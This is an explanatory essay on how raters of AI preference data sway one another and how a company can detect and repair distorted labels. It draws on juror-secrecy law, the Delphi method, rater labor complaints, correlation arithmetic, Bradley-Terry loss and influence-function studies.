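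The Supreme Court ruled five to three that a judge must be able to consider such evidence when a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The statement must tend to show that racial hostility was a significant reason for the juror's vote, so an offhand remark is not enough. The majority regarded racial bias as a recurring threat to the whole justice system, but saw drunkenness or a compromise over damages as the failure of a single jury. It also thought the usual safeguards worked less well against racial bias, since jurors may find it hard to call a fellow juror a bigot. The Court did not decide how much evidence would justify a new trial.

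Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, doubted that the Court could find a principled reason to stop at this exception. The majority pointed to 17 jurisdictions that already allowed such evidence, some for over 50 years, with no signs of more harassment or less candid deliberation. That is reassuring, but a loss of candor would be hard to detect because jurors deliberate in private.

### Where the comparison with raters fails

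Finality matters much less for labels than for verdicts, because a retrial is expensive but a company can send 50 doubtful items to a fresh panel without relabeling the rest of the dataset. A company can also collect private labels before a discussion, so it often doesn't need to ask annotators later how they first voted.

Jurors usually go home after one case, and the defendant has no say over their pay, but Ben will keep working with Ana, who may also review his performance. Secrecy protects jurors from angry litigants, but among raters it could protect a domineering team lead from her colleagues' complaints. The federal rule excludes evidence that one juror bullied another, which is the kind of evidence an auditor of raters may need to hear. Some states make exceptions, such as Minnesota, which allows jurors to testify about violence or threats of violence.

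Jurors also have a duty to consult each other, whereas raters who report on community opinion should label alone.

Some of the courts' caution is still useful. The two jurors in *Peña-Rodriguez* came forward voluntarily, and the Supreme Court required serious evidence before any further inquiry. A rating company can likewise let raters report problems at any time, but require a warning sign in the labels before it questions a whole group. If someone could lose their job because of an inquiry, the auditor should rely mainly on events that several people could confirm, as the Iowa rule does, and less on Ben's account of his own thoughts.

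### Ways to arrange the work

A company can reduce the need for investigations by controlling what raters learn about each other's opinions.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Each rater's own judgement | Mistakes a colleague would have caught | Accuracy on questions with a right answer |
| Anonymous rounds (Delphi) | Raters from a colleague's rank or persistence | Pressure to join the majority | Several rounds of labeling |
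| Discussion under pseudonyms | Junior raters from senior colleagues' rank | Who said what, except from whoever holds the key | Slower, written discussion |
| Sealed private labels | Dissenters, unless a trigger opens the labels | Influence too small to set off the trigger | An extra label per rater and a fresh panel |
| Outside auditor who reports only on groups | Individuals from their managers | Which member swayed a group | The auditor's fee, and the chance to correct one person |

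**Full separation** prevents raters from copying or pressuring each other, but they may still share a misleading briefing. It can also sacrifice substantial accuracy, since Schaekermann and colleagues found that workers improved when they discussed their labels. Suppose three raters working separately get 780 of 1,000 factual items right, and discussion would raise this to 820 if nobody had undue influence. A member who reverses 20 labels, as in the earlier low estimate, would remove at most 20 of the 40 correct labels gained, so discussion would still be worthwhile. A team lead who reverses 128 could easily outweigh that gain.

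Discussion also takes time. Khadar and colleagues report that participants in Schaekermann and colleagues' study spent up to four hours labeling and discussing ten items. Khadar and colleagues' AI questioner offers a compromise, because raters have to defend their labels without hearing a colleague's opinion. After talking to it, 28% of participants became more confident, whereas confidence had not changed in the earlier study. But confidence alone is no evidence that the AI helped, and if its questions favor one answer, it could influence every rater in the company.

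*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes **the Delphi method**, developed at the RAND Corporation, as a way to limit the effect of dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and group pressure. Participants first answer a questionnaire privately. The organizers then report the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, without saying who gave which answer, and everyone may revise. In later rounds, people whose answers fall outside that range have to justify them. The organizers circulate a summary of those reasons, collect counterarguments, and use the final median as the group's answer.

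Suppose five raters score a response for harm at 40, 50, 50, 60 and 80, and the 80 is Ana's. The median is 50, and it would still be 50 if she had given 100, so exaggerating her score gives her no extra weight. Her rank doesn't either, because her colleagues don't know which score is hers. But the middle half of the scores runs from 50 to 60, so only Ana and the rater who gave 40 must defend their scores. The method protects the group from a forceful member by putting more pressure on everyone whose score falls outside that range.

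Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the method on 14 groups of university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Part of the improvement may come from reconsidering an answer, with or without feedback. In an earlier experiment that Dalkey describes, 23 people received feedback before revising their answers to 20 questions, and another 11 revised theirs without any. The answers revised without feedback were just as accurate, and on most questions they converged about as much.

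The feedback seemed to draw people towards the middle. The middle half of the revised answers fell inside the original range on all 20 questions with feedback, compared with 13 without it. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) went further and concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

For preference labels, the feedback would be something like "four of five raters chose response 1". This hides Ana's rank, but Ben can still see that he is alone. A company could leave out the count, ask everyone for a reason, and circulate the best reasons on each side. That would be gentler on dissenters, though Dalkey's experiments did not test it. Even this version would be unsuitable for measuring community opinion. Dalkey also found the procedure "rather cumbersome", and in one of his experiments the answers were more accurate in the second round than in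 the fourth. A rating team that tries it should probably stop after one revision.

Pseudonyms let people argue freely while hiding their rank, which mattered in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with conference reviewers. But if Ana always appears as "Rater Blue", her colleagues will learn to recognize and perhaps defer to Rater Blue. Giving everyone a new name for each item avoids this. An outside auditor can keep the key that links names to people and use it to measure who switches to whose label. If managers get the key, the raters lose their protection.

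The company reads **sealed private labels** only if a group meets a condition set in advance. For example, a fresh panel relabels 50 randomly chosen items from each group. If ordinary groups disagree with such panels on 20% of items, the company might open a group's private labels when the group and panel disagree on at least 18 of the 50. Only about 0.6% of ordinary groups would reach 18 by chance.

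This trigger would catch about 76% of groups that disagree with the panel on 40% of items, but only 22% of those that disagree on 30%. It would almost never detect a member who changes 2% of the labels. It also doesn't prove influence when it goes off, because the group may just have unusual opinions. The sealed labels can help to show which explanation is right. If most members already disagreed with the panel before the discussion, nobody needs to investigate Ana.

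Before labeling begins, the company should write down what would justify opening the sealed labels, and someone outside management should hold them. Otherwise, a manager could open them to find out who disagreed with the team lead. Raters who doubt that their labels will stay sealed may give the answers they expect from the group instead of their own.

**An outside auditor who reports only on groups** can tell the company that discussion is making one team's labels worse without saying who is responsible. Testing 100 groups instead of 500 people at the 5% level also reduces the expected false alarms from 25 individuals to five groups. The company can respond by reshuffling the team or replacing its meetings with written discussion. It can't use such a report to coach or discipline one person, so it needs a separate way to handle complaints of bullying.

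Group reports can still identify people. If one report shows 30 switches in a team and another shows 12 for the same items with Ben excluded, anyone who sees both can work out that he made 18. An auditor should combine the results of very small teams and avoid overlapping reports.

### Raters' interest in talking to each other

A company could use concern about independence to justify banning all conversation between raters. Raters have good reasons to talk, including comparing their pay and finding out whether a team lead bullies other people too.

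In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint against GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary that employs many raters of Google's AI. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union accused the company of banning talk about wages in its online "social spaces" while allowing other topics unrelated to work. The union said GlobalLogic created the policy because Ricardo Levario, a task lead, had raised pay issues, and that it then fired him for doing so. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged staff to share memes and jokes but said that money and days off were "more of a one-on-one thing".

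Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, describes the policy as a ban on using the social channels at all during working hours. The policy came two weeks after Levario and others used the channels to send 1,800 colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Fraizer also reports that content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions, although the company expected 97% accuracy from them. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said the workers were Hitachi's employees.

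The manager's recorded reasons were about negativity, not about keeping labels independent. But a ban with a better reason would also have deprived raters of a way to organize and left those unsure about a guideline with fewer people to ask.

The complaint has not produced a public ruling. In December 2025, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the right of most private-sector workers to organize, still listed *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) as open, with an amended charge from May but no decision or settlement. A related case in which the union alleges retaliation and surveillance, *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer* (2025), was open in February 2026. For part of 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases, but Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) shows it was issuing rulings again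 by April 2026. Another rating company, RaterLabs, settled a charge of coercive rules in July 2025, according to the board's docket for *Raterlabs, Inc* (2024).

As Fraizer explains, US employers that let staff discuss any non-work topic on the job must also let them discuss working conditions. European law goes further for the platforms it covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive* quotes a requirement that they give workers a way to communicate "privately and securely with each other". An auditor who read those messages to look for influence would undermine that privacy.

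Raters should not discuss an item until everyone assigned to it has submitted a private label. This narrow rule would protect the labels without silencing anyone, since raters could still talk about pay, workload and their team lead at any time. They can ask questions about guidelines in a channel where every team sees the same answer. The auditor should log only the labeling discussions, because a map of all conversations would make it easy to identify people like Levario, who contact many colleagues for reasons unrelated to labels.

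### Strict separation or open deliberation

The best argument for strict separation is that preventing influence is easier than detecting it. Tests flag innocent people, and raters often don't notice or won't admit what swayed them. If raters never learn each other's opinions, nobody has to ask Ben about his team lead. Separation may not make groups much less accurate either. Dalkey compared anonymous questionnaires with structured discussions among ten people, and concluded that the median of their quick private guesses would have been more accurate than the answers they agreed on after talking. He also thought that success in swaying a group was not significantly correlated with competence. The later study of trivia teams contradicts him on this, since members gave more influence to people who performed well.

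Supporters of open deliberation can reply that separation leaves each rater's biases in place and makes them harder to find. The two jurors in the *Peña-Rodriguez* case knew about their colleague's prejudice only because he voiced it. If every juror had voted alone, he could have voted to convict for the same reason without anyone finding out. Discussion also exposes misread responses and ambiguous guidelines. If the developer has given a panel authority to decide how a system should behave, its members need to hear each other's reasons.

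Collecting private labels before discussion avoids most of this dispute, because the company keeps the raters' independent answers and can still learn from their arguments. It should use the private labels for community opinion. For factual questions, the labels given after discussion are the better default unless a fresh panel finds that they got worse. The company should also change who is in each group from time to time, so that the private labels stay independent.

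## Measuring the damage and repairing the labels

Once a company has good evidence that one rater distorted a group's labels, it needs to know how many labels got worse, whether this changed the trained model, and what to do about it. Deleting that rater's own labels and measuring the difference misses most of the effect.

### Why deleting one rater's votes is not enough

Suppose five raters compare responses X and Y. In private, three prefer Y, while rater 4 and one colleague prefer X. Rater 4 then persuades two of the three who prefer Y to switch, and the group votes 4 to 1 for X. He changed the result, since the private labels favor Y by 3 to 2. An auditor who only deletes his vote would miss this, because X still wins 3 to 1 with the votes of the two colleagues he persuaded.

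When five raters choose between two responses, deleting one vote cannot reverse the result, because it can at most turn a 3 to 2 majority into a tie. An auditor who deleted rater 4's votes and looked for reversals would find none, even if rater 4 had won every argument.

A better method is to compare each group label with the majority of the private labels. Suppose a group labels 1,000 items and on 60 of them abandons its private majority for rater 4's choice. A fresh panel agrees with the private majority on 40 of the 60 and with rater 4 on the other 20. By the panel's standard, the switches spoiled 40 labels and corrected 20, a net loss of 2% of the dataset. The auditor should report both numbers, because 30 spoiled and 30 corrected labels would give a net loss of zero even though 60 labels had changed. Some of the 60 would probably have changed without rater 4.

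### How many independent raters a group is worth

Shared opinions also make a group less informative than its size suggests. If *n* raters make errors that have an average correlation of *r*, then

effective number of raters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five raters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 (5 ÷ 3) independent raters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this effective number from the variance of an average. If *n* raters with correlation *r* each vote yes with probability *p*, the variance of their average vote is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. The effective number, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), is how many independent raters would give an average with the same variance.

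Hiring more raters has limited benefit because the effective number of raters can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 raters are equivalent to no more than two independent ones. According to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), matching five independent raters takes nine raters at a correlation of 0.1 and is impossible at 0.2.

The same arithmetic shows why deleting rater 4 doesn't help much. Suppose all five raters are equally accurate, and the other four each copy rater 4 on a random half of the items. Each colleague's errors then have a correlation of 0.5 with his and, as in the earlier copying example, 0.25 with each other's. The average over all ten pairs is 0.35, which makes the group worth about 2.1 independent raters. Deleting his labels raises this to only 2.3. If all five had made independent errors, the group would have been worth five.

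Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never have contact with each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and treated the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. On the main dataset, the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Removing any one model changed the 2.2 figure by at most 0.13, so no single model caused the correlation.

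Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and found that each panel was equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. The simulated raters could not influence each other, so their shared errors must have come from the items. An auditor should therefore compare the effective number of raters before and after discussion. If it fell from 3.1 for the private labels to 1.7 afterwards, the discussion probably made the raters more dependent on each other. The discussion may still have improved the labels, because a good discussion removes the mistakes that one person can spot and leaves those that everybody makes.

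To calculate *r*, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as a fresh panel's labels, to decide what counts as an error. Using the raw labels instead can be misleading because accurate judges will seem highly dependent if the calculation mixes items with different right answers (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). The formula is exact only if the raters' errors are equally variable (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026), so it is a rough guide for a group that mixes experts and beginners.

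### What a reversed label does to the reward model

Reward models usually learn from preference labels through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let *Δ* be the reward model's score for the response the raters chose, minus its score for the one they rejected. The model's estimate of the probability that raters would make this choice is σ(*Δ*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*Δ*)). The penalty for each label, called the Bradley-Terry loss, is

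loss = −log σ(*Δ*)

Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. If *Δ* is 2, the model gives the raters' choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If rater 4 has reversed the label, *Δ* is −2 and the loss is 2.13. A label pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 − σ(*Δ*), which is 0.12 for the original label and 0.88 for the reversed one. In this example, the label that contradicts what the model has learned therefore pulls about seven times as hard as the one that confirms it.

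Over many similar items, the opposing pulls from the labels balance when the model's probability matches the share of labels on each side. If raters choose the more cautious response half the time, the model gives no bonus for caution. If rater 4 raises that share to 65%, the bonus settles at log(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.62.

Random mistakes do less harm. If 10% of labels were reversed at random, an even split would stay even. An 80% preference would become 74%, and the score difference would shrink from 1.39 to 1.05 without changing direction. A persuasive rater with consistent tastes can therefore do more damage than a careless one who gets the same number of labels wrong.

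### Estimating which labels did harm

Retraining the reward model without each label in turn would show how much every label matters, but it would take thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the same thing from a single trained model. (The name has nothing to do with raters influencing each other.) Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give each training label *d* the score

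*I*(*d*) = −∇*L*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*d*)

Here *L* is the model's loss on a validation set, which consists of separate comparisons whose labels the auditor trusts. The gradient ∇*L* is the rate at which that loss changes as each model parameter increases, and ∇*ℓ*(*d*) is the same for the loss on label *d*. The matrix *H* measures how sharply the training loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move if label *d* counted slightly more. A positive score means giving label *d* more weight would make the model worse on the validation set.

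Suppose a reward model has only one parameter, the bonus it gives for length. The validation set contains good short answers, so a larger bonus raises the validation loss, with a gradient of 3. A label that favors a long answer has a gradient of −0.5, because a larger bonus would fit that label better. If the curvature is 2, the score is −3 × ½ × (−0.5) = 0.75, which marks the label as harmful. A label that favors a short answer, with a gradient of 0.5, would score −0.75 and count as helpful.

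Real reward models have millions or billions of parameters, so Min and colleagues approximated *H*⁻¹ and compressed the gradients. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took about 11 hours and the scoring another 92 seconds.

They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. The validation set for length held 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy held 171 in which people had preferred the less sycophantic response.

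The table gives the chance that a reversed label scored as more suspicious than an untouched one (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the responses | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set as a whole (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
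| Distance from similar validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but those models are far weaker than current ones.

Even so, most of the labels the method flags may be fine. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, it also had to flag 33.6% of the untouched ones. In a dataset of this size, that means flagging about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 others, although some of the others may already have been biased.

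The method was more accurate when limited to the labels it scored as most suspicious. Min and colleagues applied it to the original dataset, with no planted errors, and had people check the 100 highest-scoring labels. They judged 47 wrong and 38 right, and called the other 15 ties. Of 100 labels chosen at random, 13 were wrong. Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck first, but too unreliable for correcting them automatically.

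The results depend heavily on the validation set. When the researchers looked for length bias using comparisons in which people had preferred the longer response, the result fell to 0.202, so the reversed labels usually looked more helpful than the untouched ones. If rater 4 supplied the validation labels, his colleagues' honest disagreements would also look harmful. Comparisons from a different dataset, *HelpSteer2*, gave only 0.620. The validation set can be small, because the results hardly improved beyond about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy.

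### Adding up one rater's effect

An auditor could use these scores to estimate how much rater 4's opinions affected the reward model. This is an adaptation that Min and colleagues did not test, because they planted the errors themselves and did not study raters who influence each other. It would take three steps:

1. A fresh panel privately labels at least 100 comparisons of the same kind as the training data but not in it. These become the validation set.
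2. The auditor calculates an influence score for every training label.
3. The auditor adds up the scores of rater 4's own labels and of his colleagues' labels that switched towards his after discussion.

If the company trains on one group label per item, the third step should instead cover the group labels that match rater 4's private label but contradict the majority of the private labels.

Suppose rater 4's own labels have a total score of 3 and the labels that switched towards his have a total of 9, for a combined total of 12. An auditor who looked only at his own labels would find a quarter of the estimated harm. Larger sets of labels tend to have larger totals, so the auditor should compare the combined total with totals for other members and for random sets of the same size. A negative total would mean that rater 4's opinions improved the model by the panel's standard.

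Some evidence supports adding up scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) added up the scores of all the examples each crowdworker had written for a dataset of sentence pairs, then compared each total with the effect of removing that worker's examples and retraining the model. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. In their other tests, the totals usually ranked groups correctly but understated each group's effect.

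Koh and colleagues also point out that removing one of several similar examples may change very little, even if removing all of them would change a lot. They used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a reward model, so the totals may be less accurate for a reward model. The scores from their software measure the effect of removing an example, so a positive score means that the example helped.

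The total estimates the effect of deleting the labels. Reversing them should have a larger effect, because each label would then train the reward model toward the opposite choice. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the estimated effect of reversing a label is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times the effect of deleting it, where *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. The effect is twice as large if *p* is 50% and five times as large if *p* is 80%.

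### Retraining with and without the affected labels

Influence scores are approximations, so a company that can afford to retrain its reward model should do so. It needs at least four versions, each trained several times because results vary from run to run:

- one with the original group labels
- one without the affected items
- one with the private majority restored on the affected items
- one without an equal number of randomly chosen items, to show the effect of having less data

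The auditor then compares their choices with a fresh panel's labels. Suppose the original and restored versions make different choices on 100 of 1,000 comparisons, and the panel sides with the restored version on 62 of them. Restoring the labels would have raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

If rater 4 had strong views on only one kind of item, overall accuracy can hide the effect, so the auditor should also test that kind separately. But a test set with only one side of an argument can make an overcorrection look like a success, as Min and colleagues' retraining shows. They reversed the labels with the highest influence scores and tested the new reward models on two sets of comparisons.

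| Labels used to train the model | Correct when people preferred the shorter response | Correct when people preferred the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 6.56% reversed, as many as the researchers planted | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Clean data | 58.5% | 41.8% |

On both test sets together, all of these models were right on between 47% and 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Reversing 9.84% of the labels seems to beat even clean data in the first column, but most of that apparent improvement was a shift towards favouring short responses. The sycophancy experiment was more encouraging, with combined accuracy rising from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for clean data, although the two test sets held only 321 comparisons.

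Correcting the dataset doesn't change a language model that the company has already trained. If the restored reward model scores responses much as the old one did, the company can correct its records and keep the language model as it is. Otherwise, it also has to repeat the reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it is right | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the private labels | The labels should show community opinion, or discussion made them worse | Any mistakes that the discussion corrected |
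| Relabel with a fresh panel | The private labels are missing or already show a colleague's influence | Several new labels per item |
| Count a copying group as one vote | Several raters submitted one person's answer | Real evidence, if they agreed independently |
| Keep the split | Reasonable people disagree | More raters per item and a change to the training method |
| Discard the items | The prompt or both responses are poor, or nobody suitable can relabel them | Data, often on the most disputed topics |

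**Restoring private labels** is the cheapest repair if the company has them. But the company should not restore only the items on which the group adopted rater 4's view. If he usually argued for caution, that would undo shifts towards caution and keep shifts away from it, so the dataset would lean the other way. The company should either restore the private labels on all the items the group discussed or have a fresh panel check every item on which discussion changed the group's label.

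**Relabeling** suits factual questions, where some of the switches were probably improvements. Suppose a team lead has reversed 128 labels, as in the earlier high estimate. Five new raters per item would give 640 labels. The company needs fewer labels if it starts with three raters per item and adds two more only when the three disagree. The majority is the same as with five raters, because three matching votes already decide it. If each rater is right 70% of the time, this method takes about 545 labels.

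Software can also clean suspicious labels without a panel. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic ways of cleaning preference data and found that removing suspicious comparisons generally worked better than reversing them. In one method, six reward models voted on whether each label was wrong. The researchers trained language models on the cleaned versions of *HelpSteer2* and scored their responses with a separate reward model. The average score was 6.51 with no cleaning, 6.83 after removal and 5.46 after reversal. On Anthropic's data, reversal did better than no cleaning (7.01 against 6.00), but removal scored slightly higher, at 7.29.

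Yeh and Li read some of the flagged comparisons and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and that some had correct labels. Reversing a label can't fix a poor prompt, and it makes a correct label wrong. In Min and colleagues' check, reversing the 100 highest-scoring labels would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38. This objection is weaker against restoring private labels, because the company then knows what the raters thought rather than guessing.

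**Counting a copying group as one vote** can make the right answer win or stop it from winning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018) give an example of each in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*. In the first, six people label a picture of a butterfly. Three say "leaf", but two of them copied the third. Two others say "butterfly" and one says "bird". "Leaf" has the most votes, but "butterfly" wins once we remove the two copies. In the second, four people independently recognize a hummingbird, one says "bee" and one says "leaf". If we mistake the four for copiers and keep only one of their votes, "hummingbird" ties with "bee" and "leaf".

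In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, three raters colluded and the average rater was right 70% of the time. Removing the answers their method flagged as copied raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 79% to 91%. The researchers had planted the copying and tuned the method on similar simulations, so a company should expect a smaller improvement. If Ben copied Ana on only some items and an access log shows which, the company should drop only those labels. If it knows only that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it could give each two thirds of a vote, because together they provide about as much information as 1.3 independent raters.

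If most of a team copied one person, the company needs to collect new labels, because weighting the existing ones cannot recover opinions that nobody formed. In Kohli's study, the standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the AI panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and the Dawid-Skene model sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote.

**Keeping the split** means storing "60% preferred Y" where the company would otherwise store "Y". The Bradley-Terry loss can then use both sides:

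loss = −0.6 log σ(*Δ*) − 0.4 log σ(−*Δ*)

Here *Δ* is the score for Y minus the score for X. The loss is lowest when the model gives Y a probability of 60%, which means a score difference of about 0.4. With a single label for Y, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a question that nearly evenly divided the raters. The split has to come from the private labels because, in the example at the start of this section, the vote after discussion would record 20% support for Y instead of 60%.

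**Discarding items** is safest when the comparison itself is bad. Yeh and Li tested two methods that require choosing how much data to remove, and judged that removing 20–30% usually worked best. They used noisy public datasets, so their result doesn't justify removing that much because of one rater. Because people argue most about controversial items, discarding everything rater 4 argued about may leave the reward model with few examples of the questions where guidance matters most.

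### How many raters an item needs

Support from three people out of five is a poor estimate of support in a whole community. If the five were a random sample, the community's support could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. It is the source of The Decoder's figure of more than ten ratings per item.

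The researchers simulated raters and two AI models, using existing datasets to make the raters' disagreements realistic. One model gave the same mix of answers as the raters, and the other gave a somewhat different mix. The smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish the two models depended on whether the researchers compared the models with the raters' majority vote or with the full spread of the raters' answers.

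| Dataset | Majority vote: total ratings | Raters per item | Full spread: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the study, that one to five raters per item are often too few to capture the range of opinion. For a majority vote, they recommend adding items instead of raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten raters per item are too few for many common measures.

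A company should not copy the most extreme designs in the table. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments. That might be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but eight comments could hardly represent everything people find toxic. Pandita and colleagues studied testing models rather than training them, and did not collect new ratings to check their results. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), found that the necessary budget grows when the simulation accounts for raters' individual habits.

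This suggests using two panels of different sizes for the repair. Three to five raters per item are a reasonable choice for factual training labels, where the company wants a majority answer. More than ten are better for comparisons meant to show the range of opinion, including any in the validation set. The raters should label separately, because the simulations assume that they do. If contact between ten raters gave their answers a correlation of just 0.1, their labels would be worth about as much as those of five independent raters.
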